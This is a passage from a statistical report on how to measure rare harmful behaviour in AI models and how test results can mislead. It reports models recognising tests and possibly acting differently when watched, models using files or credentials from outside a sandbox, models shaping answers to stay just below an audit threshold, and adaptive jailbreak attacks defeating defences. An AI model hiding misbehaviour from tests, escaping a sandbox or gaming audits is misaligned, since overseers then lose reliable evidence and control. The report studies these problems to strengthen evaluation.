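| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 59% |

If the harm rate is 1%, a test with 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful responses, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. If the rate is 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many. Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than putting an upper bound on one. To detect a halving of a 1% rate with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model if each model answers separate prompts. Giving both models the same prompts could reduce that number.

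Developers' reports often leave out the counts needed for such calculations. In nine public documents, Kaur found only one result with both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. In that result, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per answer would be more useful, because users receive individual answers, but it is unknown. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

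A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The benchmarks are meant to resemble real attacks and may still do so, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

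### Sampling where failures are likely

Evaluators can get more from the same number of trials if they know roughly where the failures are. Importance sampling means drawing those cases more often than they occur in reality, and then giving each a smaller weight to compensate. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ f(z) × P(z) / Q(z)

where f(z) is 1 if case z fails and 0 otherwise, P(z) is how often the case occurs in reality, and Q(z) is how often the evaluator draws it.

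Suppose 1% of requests concern medicines, and the model fails on 1% of those and on nothing else. The true failure rate is one in 10,000, and an ordinary sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one failure. If half of the sample instead concerns medicines, it contains about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is again one in 10,000 but far more precise.

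Suppose the model also fails on every request in a rare dialect, and these make up one request in 10,000, which doubles the true failure rate. There is a 60% chance that none of the 5,000 requests that do not concern medicines are in the dialect. The evaluator would then report the old estimate, with a standard error of only 14%, and could not tell from the data that it was half the true rate.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to 99.999% reliability, used importance sampling on school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 variants made by changing names and numbers. The failures clustered in particular variants. On a problem about coloured balls, for example, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue.

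The cross-entropy method found these clusters automatically. It starts with all variants equally likely, then after each round raises the probability of the names and numbers that appear in problems the model got wrong. After ten rounds, the researchers mixed in ordinary variants to make up 10% to 50% of the final sample, so that no single failure could have an enormous weight.

In the best case, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, the method needed 1/156 as many trials as ordinary sampling to give an equally precise estimate. For every other combination of model and problem, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and for most it was far smaller. On a problem where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time, with failures spread widely, the method needed almost as many trials as ordinary sampling. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers, which removes random slips.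 They expect the method to work less well for single answers, which are what most users get.

The cross-entropy method requires some observed failures. When a model never failed, Kim and colleagues used the zero-failure bound instead. A million trials without a failure showed that the failure rate was below 0.00053%, at 99% confidence.

### Making the model itself more likely to fail

Models generate text partly at random, so even a fixed prompt can in rare cases produce a harmful answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this risk by changing the model instead of the prompts. The method adjusts the parameters of a copy of the model until it often produces the rare event, then weights each of the copy's answers by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the copy.

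They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events in which particular tokens appeared with probabilities below one in ten million, even including the computation needed to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the estimates were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion but far too rough for most margins. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. For actual harmful answers, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier method by Angell and colleagues that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples at probabilities around one in 10,000.

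The altered copy may learn only the easiest way to produce the event. The weights of its answers then look stable, because the answers that would make them unstable never appear in the sample. Those missing answers can have huge weights. If the copy is half as likely as the original to choose the right token at each of 20 steps, the resulting answer has a weight of about a million. Yang and colleagues penalise the copy for differing too much from the original, but they warn that we cannot be sure from the observed weights that the copy has covered every way to produce the event.

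Other methods can miss the event completely. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, combine several samples, each pushed towards the rare event to a different degree. To generate these samples, they repeatedly cut an answer at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and keep or reject the new version. They used this to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never produced one. An evaluator who did not know the true probability might have found that result reassuring.

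A lower bound on the probability of harm avoids this kind of false reassurance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all the answers a model could give to one prompt as a branching tree. Its method steers a search towards harmful branches and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. If the judge labels the answers correctly, this total can't exceed the true probability of harm. It can be above zero even when ordinary sampling finds no harm. The bound can prove that a model is too dangerous, but it can't prove that a model is safe enough, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

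### Splitting a rare event into stages

If a rare event happens only after several less rare ones, evaluators can estimate the steps separately and multiply:

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(event, given the last stage)

An event with a probability of one in a million might be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 trials per stage, the standard error of the product is about 23% of its value if the stages' errors are independent. Ordinary sampling would need about 19 million trials for the same precision, compared with 6,000 here.

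In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often very small models, with one to four layers, would pick a particular token after random input. They defined the stages by how close the model's internal state had come to making that token its first choice. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and the reference values for them came from 4.3 billion trials.

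Older methods that searched for inputs leading to the token often found none and estimated its probability as exactly zero. The staged method largely avoided this and was closer to the truth on average, although it badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens. Another method usually overestimated the probabilities but scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, so a cautious safety evaluator might prefer it.

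The staged method starts each stage from the cases that survived the previous one. If some failures develop from cases that score poorly at an early stage, the method drops those cases, and the product of the stage probabilities can be far too small even when every later stage looks precise. Parulekar and Liu name other sources of error, including internal states that no real text could produce. They describe their results as estimates, which should not be used alone as guarantees.

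Evaluators also test in stages whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers. They divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published test with four milestones, in which two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each milestone.

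At 97.5% confidence, one model's 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088⁴, or about six in 100,000. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have ruled out only success rates above 8.8%, so testing in stages lowers the upper limit by a factor of more than a thousand.

How long that protection lasts depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. With the 40 clean runs, the limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is only 10. A report of the clean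 runs therefore needs to say which case applies.

Multiplying the milestone success rates also assumes that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever happened before. The milestone test does not check this assumption. Suppose one agent in ten starts with a strategy that works at every milestone, and the other nine always fail. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate at each of the four milestones. Multiplying those rates gives one in 10,000, but the true rate of completing the whole task is one in ten. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example, and they cite evidence from Højmark and colleagues that milestone tests can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

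### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

All these methods estimate the probability of a failure that someone has already defined. A developer may be more worried about failures of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for problems such as counting animal species, gives the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before:

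number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a developer tests an agent in 1,000 sessions and finds 50 failures, at most one per session. The failures fall into 20 types, eight of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next session brings a new type of failure is 8 / 1,000, or 0.8%. This is because any of the 1,000 sessions could have come last, and only eight of them would have shown a type of failure not seen in the other 999.

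The estimate is zero whenever no failure type occurred exactly once, including when there were no failures. After a clean test, any failure would be new, so the zero-failure bound of 3/n also applies to unseen failures.

A developer would like to check this estimate after every session and stop when it is low enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible with a form of betting similar to e-values. The probability being estimated changes during testing, but it can only fall, because each new type of failure found leaves fewer to discover. Earlier sessions therefore still provide an upper limit for later ones.

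The method was tested on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. The failures an AI judge had found in them were grouped into 538 types. At first, about 15% of sessions would have shown a new type of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this figure was below 10%. This is a modest assurance for so much testing, since a new type might still appear in almost one session in ten. When an AI labelled most sessions and people checked only some, the number of human labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

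The guarantee applies to the population of sessions that the developer samples from. Li and colleagues can correct for a different mix of tasks in real use if the developer knows how much more or less common each task will be than in the test, but not for tasks that the test never samples. The result also depends on what counts as a new type of failure, and the method treats a misnamed file and a deleted database alike. Li and colleagues add that if a failure too unlikely to detect could cause unlimited harm, no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected damage.

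### When the full test is itself too small

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 10,000. The full test has 520 prompts, and a developer proposes a short test that uses a random fifth of them. The full test finds no harmful answers 95% of the time, and in those cases the short test finds none either. Overall, the two tests agree on whether the model is harmful about 96% of the time, so a replay of stored answers would make the short test look like an excellent substitute.

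The short and full tests agree because both are too small to find the harm. A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate of 2.8% in the short test and 0.57% in the full test, both far above the true rate of 0.01%. Even if the two tests are equivalent beyond doubt, their equivalence gives no assurance about the harm. The same applies when a new model and its reference model both give zero harmful answers.

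For harms below the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and say openly which other evidence they rely on. This could include studies of the model's internal workings and trials that measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Kaur has not yet calculated how much any of these could show.

### Harms common enough to sample

Kaur argues that safety benchmarks still have value because most of the harms they cover, such as biased answers or compliance with ordinary harmful requests, are common enough for sampling to work. At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean answers halve the odds of elevated risk and 458 reduce them tenfold. A developer could cut a 520-prompt test to 299 prompts, and a model with that harm rate would still have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Attack prompts also help because they provoke harmful answers much more often than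 everyday requests do.

This is a good defence of testing for common harms, and of testing less for them. But a developer doesn't know the harm rate before the test, and a clean result on 520 prompts is consistent with both a rate of 0.3% and one of 0.0003%, so the developer has to plan the test around the highest rate people would tolerate. If that is 1%, as it might be for mildly insulting answers, 520 clean answers are enough. If it is one in 100,000, as it might be for practical help with a biological weapon, the developer would need about 300,000 clean answers.

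## What happens to the statistics when attackers, developers or models adapt

Even 300,000 test answers with no harmful ones support an upper limit of one harmful answer in 100,000 only if three assumptions hold. The trials must be independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. The failure rate must be the same in use as in the test, and the test prompts must resemble those that people will send. Comparisons between two models depend on the same assumptions, which can fail when someone adapts to the test or the safeguards.

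| Who adapts | How | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | They learn from failed attempts and reuse successful ones | Attempts are no longer independent, and the failure rate rises |
| Developers | They train a model on the test prompts, or pick the version that scores best on them | The model behaves better on the test prompts than on real ones |
| Models | They recognise a test and behave differently in it | The failure rate in the test differs from the rate in use |

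Asking more questions of the same kind solves none of these problems.

### One success is enough

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of attack attempts and the new model in 0.2%. The difference is a twentieth of a 2-point margin, so the new model easily counts as non-inferior. But an attacker may need only one harmful answer and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

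1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Attempts | Reference model (0.1%) | New model (0.2%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 0.7 |

After 1,000 attempts the difference is more than ten times the margin. After 5,000 it has almost disappeared, because the attacker nearly always succeeds against both models. A non-inferiority test at 5,000 attempts would accept the new model, although neither model offers much protection.

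An evaluator could instead require the two models' chances of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts to differ by at most 2 percentage points. The new model's failure rate per attempt could then be no higher than about 0.1056%, a margin of less than 0.006 percentage points. If the models are equally safe and seldom fail on the same prompt, the formula for a paired test gives a sample size of about 4 million prompts.

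### Why the average failure rate is not enough

The table assumes that every harmful request has the same chance of success. In practice, a model may refuse some requests every time and occasionally comply with others, and this variation in success rates matters as much as the average rate.

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt. Model B complies 40% of the time with one request in 20 and never with the rest, so its average is 2%. With one attempt per request, B looks twice as dangerous as A. After 100 attempts per request, A has complied at least once with 63% of the requests and B with only 5%.

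Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict what persistent attackers will achieve. They describe the requests' chances of success with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If S is the share of requests on which at least one of n attempts succeeded, the predicted share after N attempts is

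1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve. When many requests have almost no chance of success, α is small and the share of requests that have succeeded rises slowly with more attempts. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000.

They tried this on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler formula, which assumes that each request will keep succeeding at its observed rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations because it gives a request that has failed 100 times no chance of ever succeeding. The true shares after 1,000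 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%. One attack method had a lower success rate than another after the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

These results also suggest that an evaluator can test fewer requests with a modest loss of accuracy. When Feng and colleagues used 80 requests instead of 159, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9. Making only one attempt per request would be far worse, because the evaluator could then estimate the average success rate but not how much it varies between requests. The method assumes that attempts are independent and that the attack does not change, so it predicts the success of an attacker who keeps repeating the same attack but not of one who learns. The fitted curve applies only to the kind of requests, attack and judge used to produce it.

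Repeating a prompt can reveal failures even without an attacker. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested four models on 90 prompts with the randomness turned off. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 answers per prompt, every model failed some of the time, and each got through fewer prompts without a failure. Part of that drop occurs simply because a model has more chances to fail in 100 answers than in three.

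The study also shows how much a comparison depends on the definition of failure. Google's Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Also counting other failures to refuse raised the ratio to 11, and adding incoherent answers lowered it to 2.5.

### Success rates that measure different things

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the evaluators counted attempts in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often had not. In one published comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers who made the comparison had counted the new attack as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, but had judged the older one on a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time per answer would succeed 98% of the time with 392 attempts.

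Chouldechova and colleagues sampled answers from two older Llama models at 49 settings, some of which made the answers more random. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The rate of at least one success in 49 answers rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance. A developer who reported only the single-answer rate would have seen almost no change in safety.

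Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that another study had treated as harmful. Under OpenAI's policy, answering was clearly prohibited for one prompt, borderline for seven and clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence of danger. They also found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code, so readers may be unable to tell whether two rates are comparable.

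### Attackers who learn

A real attacker can use each failure to improve the next attempt, but a test of independent attempts measures only the starting success rate. Suppose the chance of success per attempt starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 failures. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is then 96%, compared with 39% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%.

Attackers also reuse attacks that work. Suppose one in every 200 possible attacks always succeeds and the others never do. A test of 520 randomly chosen attacks has a 7% chance of finding no successful one, which would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the success rate. This bound is correct for random attacks, whose true success rate is 0.5%. But an attacker who tries them at random needs 200 attempts on average to find one that works, and from then on the attacker and anyone they share it with can use it with a 100% success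 rate.

Experiments confirm that the gap can be this large. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Well-resourced attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which all eight defences failed.

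### Tuning a model to a visible test

Developers can make test results misleading about how a model behaves in use without intending to cheat. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true harm rate of 3%, and runs the same 520-prompt test on each. The scores will differ by chance, and the lowest measured harm rate will typically be about 1.6%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the true harm rate will be almost twice the published one.

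Selection also undermines the 5% limit on false acceptance. If 20 versions are all exactly at the margin and the developer releases any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This assumes the results are independent. Testing every version on the same questions makes the results more alike and lowers the figure, but the figure can still be far above 5%.

Training on the test has a stronger effect. A model that has learned to refuse the 520 prompts in a test may give no harmful responses to them while its harm rate on other prompts remains 3%. Anthropic warned of such problems in a November 2026 paper, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Models can score well without the intended behaviour if questions are predictable, answers are accessible during the test, or test questions have entered the training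 data. A model that refuses every question about suicide would also score well on a test that counts refusals, though a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and information on how to reach human help.

There are few measurements of how far this inflates safety scores, and the clearest come from the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. Four of these used known attacks to train the model or optimise its instructions, which was meant to help it resist new attacks too. None of the four proved robust. This evidence covers defences added to models rather than whole models. The researchers who built the defences also had no model release depending on their results, so a company that tunes a model against a benchmark has at least as much reason to stop once the score looks good.

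A developer can also tune a model to score well with an AI judge. According to Kumari, Anthropic notes that such a judge may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if the answer also contains harmful information. Suppose a reference model has a true harm rate of 5% and the judge flags 80% of its harmful answers, giving a measured harm rate of 4%. If training has taught the new model to add warnings, the judge might flag only 40% of its harmful answers. The new model would then have the same measured rate of 4% even if its true harm rate were 10%.

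An evaluator who reports only the judge's overall accuracy could miss that it makes different kinds of mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but because its mistakes differ, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for both models therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

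### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if a detail in a scenario, such as an implausible request, suggests that it is a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They can measure it from what the model writes or from its internal activity, and the two methods give different figures.

Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown evaluation awareness in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model privately considered it might be in a test. Anthropic later wrote that Mythos 5 had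 significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put this awareness into words.

In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These four figures can be compared with each other, but not with the earlier 13% and 29%, which used different definitions. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

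Developers may find it hard to remove a model's awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a small training run in which researchers first filtered out the examples that showed this awareness. The awareness still increased during training.

It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that misaligned behaviour increased slightly when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of recognition in Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. The direction is not obvious. A model that suspects a test may behave better to pass it, or it may act recklessly because it believes nothing real is at stake.

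A worst case gives an idea of what is possible. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share g of the scenarios and would misbehave at rate p in real use, the test measures

(1 − g) × p

If g rises from 35% to 43%, as it did between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the real rate can be 14% higher while the measured rate stays the same. That error is small compared with some of the improvements Anthropic has measured. Help Net Security reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. In this worst case, the increase in recognition would lower the measured rate from 21% to only about 18%. Most of the improvement must have another cause, unless Mythos 5.2 recognised the sandbox scenarios far more often than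 those in the audit.

Recognition weakens a test much more if it affects the whole test at once. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising the test from its style and behaving well throughout. The model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the evaluator adds. A clean result can therefore reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a factor of ten. A regulator who starts from even odds and wants odds of 1 to 100 before release could not reach them with that test alone.

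Redwood Research argues that if Mythos Preview were misaligned, Anthropic's assessment of it would be less reliable, so training a model well and checking it afterwards could fail together as safeguards. For Mythos 5.2, in addition to such tests, Anthropic used monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and studies of the model's internal workings, and it judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. But its August Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

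### Where a fixed test still helps

A model can therefore be non-inferior on a fixed set of attacks and still be inferior against attackers who adapt. The test compares average failure rates on one list of attacks, while a determined attacker's success depends on the weakest point they can find before giving up. Two models can have the same average but very different weakest points. Model A in the earlier example had the better average but complied with far more requests after 100 attempts.

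A bad result on a fixed set of known attacks is more informative than a good one. If a new model fails on these attacks much more often than its predecessor did, people who copy them will also succeed more often, and a developer can find this out with little effort. A good result shows only that the model resists these attacks, which is useful if most attackers just copy them.

Fixed tests are most useful for measuring accidental harm to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice in reply to a sincere question. These users do not search for harmful answers or try to reproduce them, so the relevant measure is the total number of harmful answers. An equivalence margin based on a tolerable level of harm is therefore meaningful, provided that the prompts resemble real requests, the developer has not tuned the model to them, and the model does not treat them as a test.

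Ordinary users adapt a little, since someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question or add details. Kumari reports that Anthropic therefore recommends judging whole conversations and failing a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. If each answer has an independent 0.2% chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten answers has about a 2% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. An evaluator who wants to limit the share of conversations with harmful answers also has to set a margin for conversations, because a margin of 2 points per answer could allow nearly 20 points per conversation.

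## Methods that stay valid under adaptation

Evaluators cannot stop developers, attackers and models from adapting, but they can design tests whose guarantees remain valid when this happens. They can test at unpredictable times, limit what each result reveals, give attackers the same opportunity to adapt to both models being compared, or continue monitoring after release.

### Secret random inspection

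A developer who knows which versions will be tested can take less care with the others. Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources checks a party that has a reason to break the rules. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace them to work on arms control in the 1960s.

Suppose a developer gains g from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses L if the inspector catches it. The inspector secretly tests a random fraction f of versions, and each test has power w, so the chance of catching a violation is fw. On average, a violation brings the developer

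(1 − fw) × g − fw × L

This is zero or less, so that the violation doesn't pay, when

f ≥ g / (w × (g + L))

With a gain from violating of g = 1, a penalty of L = 9 and a detection probability of w = 0.8, the inspector has to test 12.5% of versions to deter the developer. If the penalty only equals the gain, this rises to 62.5%. If the penalty is less than a quarter of the gain, even testing every version doesn't deter the developer, because the test misses a fifth of violations.

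If obeying the rules costs the developer an extra 0.5, the temptation grows to 1.5 and the inspector has to test 18.75% of versions instead of 12.5%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes such costs in a similar condition for AI agents, but its final inequality gives them the wrong sign. False alarms also weaken deterrence because they punish honest developers too, as *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows. If 5% of tests wrongly accuse an honest developer, and a false accusation costs as much as a true one, the original 12.5% rises to 13.2%.

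The inspector must also commit to the schedule. Once testing deters violations, every test comes back clean, and the inspector is tempted to save money by testing less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a related "paradox of penalties" in which, if the inspector is free to choose, a larger penalty leads to fewer inspections, and how often the other party complies depends only on the inspector's own costs and benefits. The inspector can remove this choice by publishing a rule that a random draw decides which versions to test, while keeping the draws secret.

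Fixing the number of inspections creates another problem, because the developer can count them and know when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) works out the best schedule for an inspector whose tests always catch a violation. Suppose there are 12 monthly versions, one surprise test, and a penalty nine times the gain from a violation. The inspector should use the test with probability 1/21 in each of the first 11 months and 10/21 in the last. The developer then obeys the rules until the test has taken place, and can safely break them afterwards. There is a 52% chance that the test takes place before the last month. Deciding at random for each version separately whether to test it avoids the problem, because a test in March then doesn't lower the chance of one in April.

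*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) audited language models during training and found that, with the expected penalty held constant, each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the models' win rate with a separate judge by 3.9 percentage points. This differs from the simple game, where a rare test with a heavy penalty deters as well as a frequent test with a light one. Audits aimed at answers above a suspicion threshold helped about as much per audit as random ones, but some of the models' answers gathered just below the threshold, which can't happen with random audits because they have no threshold.

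Inspectors also have to go unrecognised. In Munich, fines from ticket checks on public transport covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised them in advance. Test prompts that a developer or a model can tell apart from ordinary traffic have the same weakness.

Random inspection deters developers because they can lose their reputation, customers and licence to operate. An anonymous attacker with a disposable account loses almost nothing when caught. If L is zero, the condition becomes fw ≥ 1, so the inspector would have to catch every attempt. Random inspection also doesn't deter accidents, because nobody chooses to have them.

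### Sampling from a stream that an adversary shapes

An evaluator can also review a random sample of real requests. If attackers can tell which requests the evaluator has reviewed, perhaps because a warning follows, they can use that to choose their next requests.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) shows how an adversary can make a random sample badly unrepresentative of a stream of numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary first sends 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. It then sends the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each new number is larger than every earlier number the sampler kept and smaller than every one it rejected. The sample therefore ends up containing exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, even though the sampler chose them at random.

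This attack needs extremely precise numbers, and a larger sample defeats it when the number of categories is limited. Suppose the evaluator wants the share of requests in every category to be right within ε, with a risk of failure of at most δ. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a random sample of k requests is enough, whatever the adversary does, if

k ≥ 2 × (ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

Here |R| is the number of categories, which may overlap. Without an adaptive adversary, the sample size depends instead on the VC dimension, a measure of how many ways the categories can divide a set of requests. The VC dimension can be far smaller than ln|R|.

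For example, suppose a program gives every request a risk score, and the evaluator wants to estimate the share of requests above each of a million thresholds to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The VC dimension is 1, and about 4,600 requests are enough if nobody adapts. Against an adaptive adversary, the formula gives about 88,000, or 19 times as many. With a thousand thresholds, it gives about 53,000. Some increase is unavoidable, since Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that a sample much smaller than ln|R| can fail.

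The guarantee covers reservoir sampling, which keeps a sample of fixed size k. The sampler keeps the first k requests. After that, it adds the i-th request with probability k/i, and each time it adds one, it discards a random request already in the sample. The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the whole sample at every step, as long as the adversary cannot predict the next random choice. With a slightly larger sample, the guarantee holds throughout the stream and not only at the end.

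An error of 2 percentage points is still far too large for measuring a harm that appears in one request in 10,000. The result also describes only the requests that have already arrived, and an attacker can behave differently later.

### Test sets that developers can reuse

A hidden test set gradually loses its value if developers see their scores and adjust their models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. They built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. It scored over 63% on the hidden set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

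Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the developer learns. Applied to a safety test with public practice prompts and a hidden set, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator measures the model's harm rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates are close, the evaluator reports only the practice rate, which the developer already knows.
3. If they are far apart, the evaluator reports the hidden rate with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
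4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator retires the hidden set.

The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold for "close". In the experiment with random labels, this stopped the classifier from fitting the hidden set, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true value.

In theory, the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them count against the budget. But the constants in the proof are so large that 100 submissions, with a budget of ten, an error of 2 points and 95% confidence, require about 345 million hidden prompts. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used much looser ones, which work in practice but are not covered by the proof.

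A developer who only needs permission to release a model can work with less feedback. Suppose the evaluator answers only "pass" or "fail", and the process ends at the first pass. The only feedback a developer can have received before a fifth submission is four fails, so the evaluator can treat the fifth model as if the developer had chosen it without seeing the hidden set. The risks of false acceptance then add up across submissions. To keep the total at 5% over 20 submissions, the evaluator allows each test a risk of 0.25%. For a paired comparison with 14% discordance and a 2-point margin, this raises the number of questions from 2,164 to about 4,660, and the evaluator can use the same questions for all 20 submissions.

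If testing continues after a pass, the number of possible histories doubles with every decision. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) divides the permitted error among all these histories. Ten decisions produce 1,023 possible tests, and dividing the error equally among them requires about 7,900 questions in the same example. This number is surprisingly small because the sample size grows only slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

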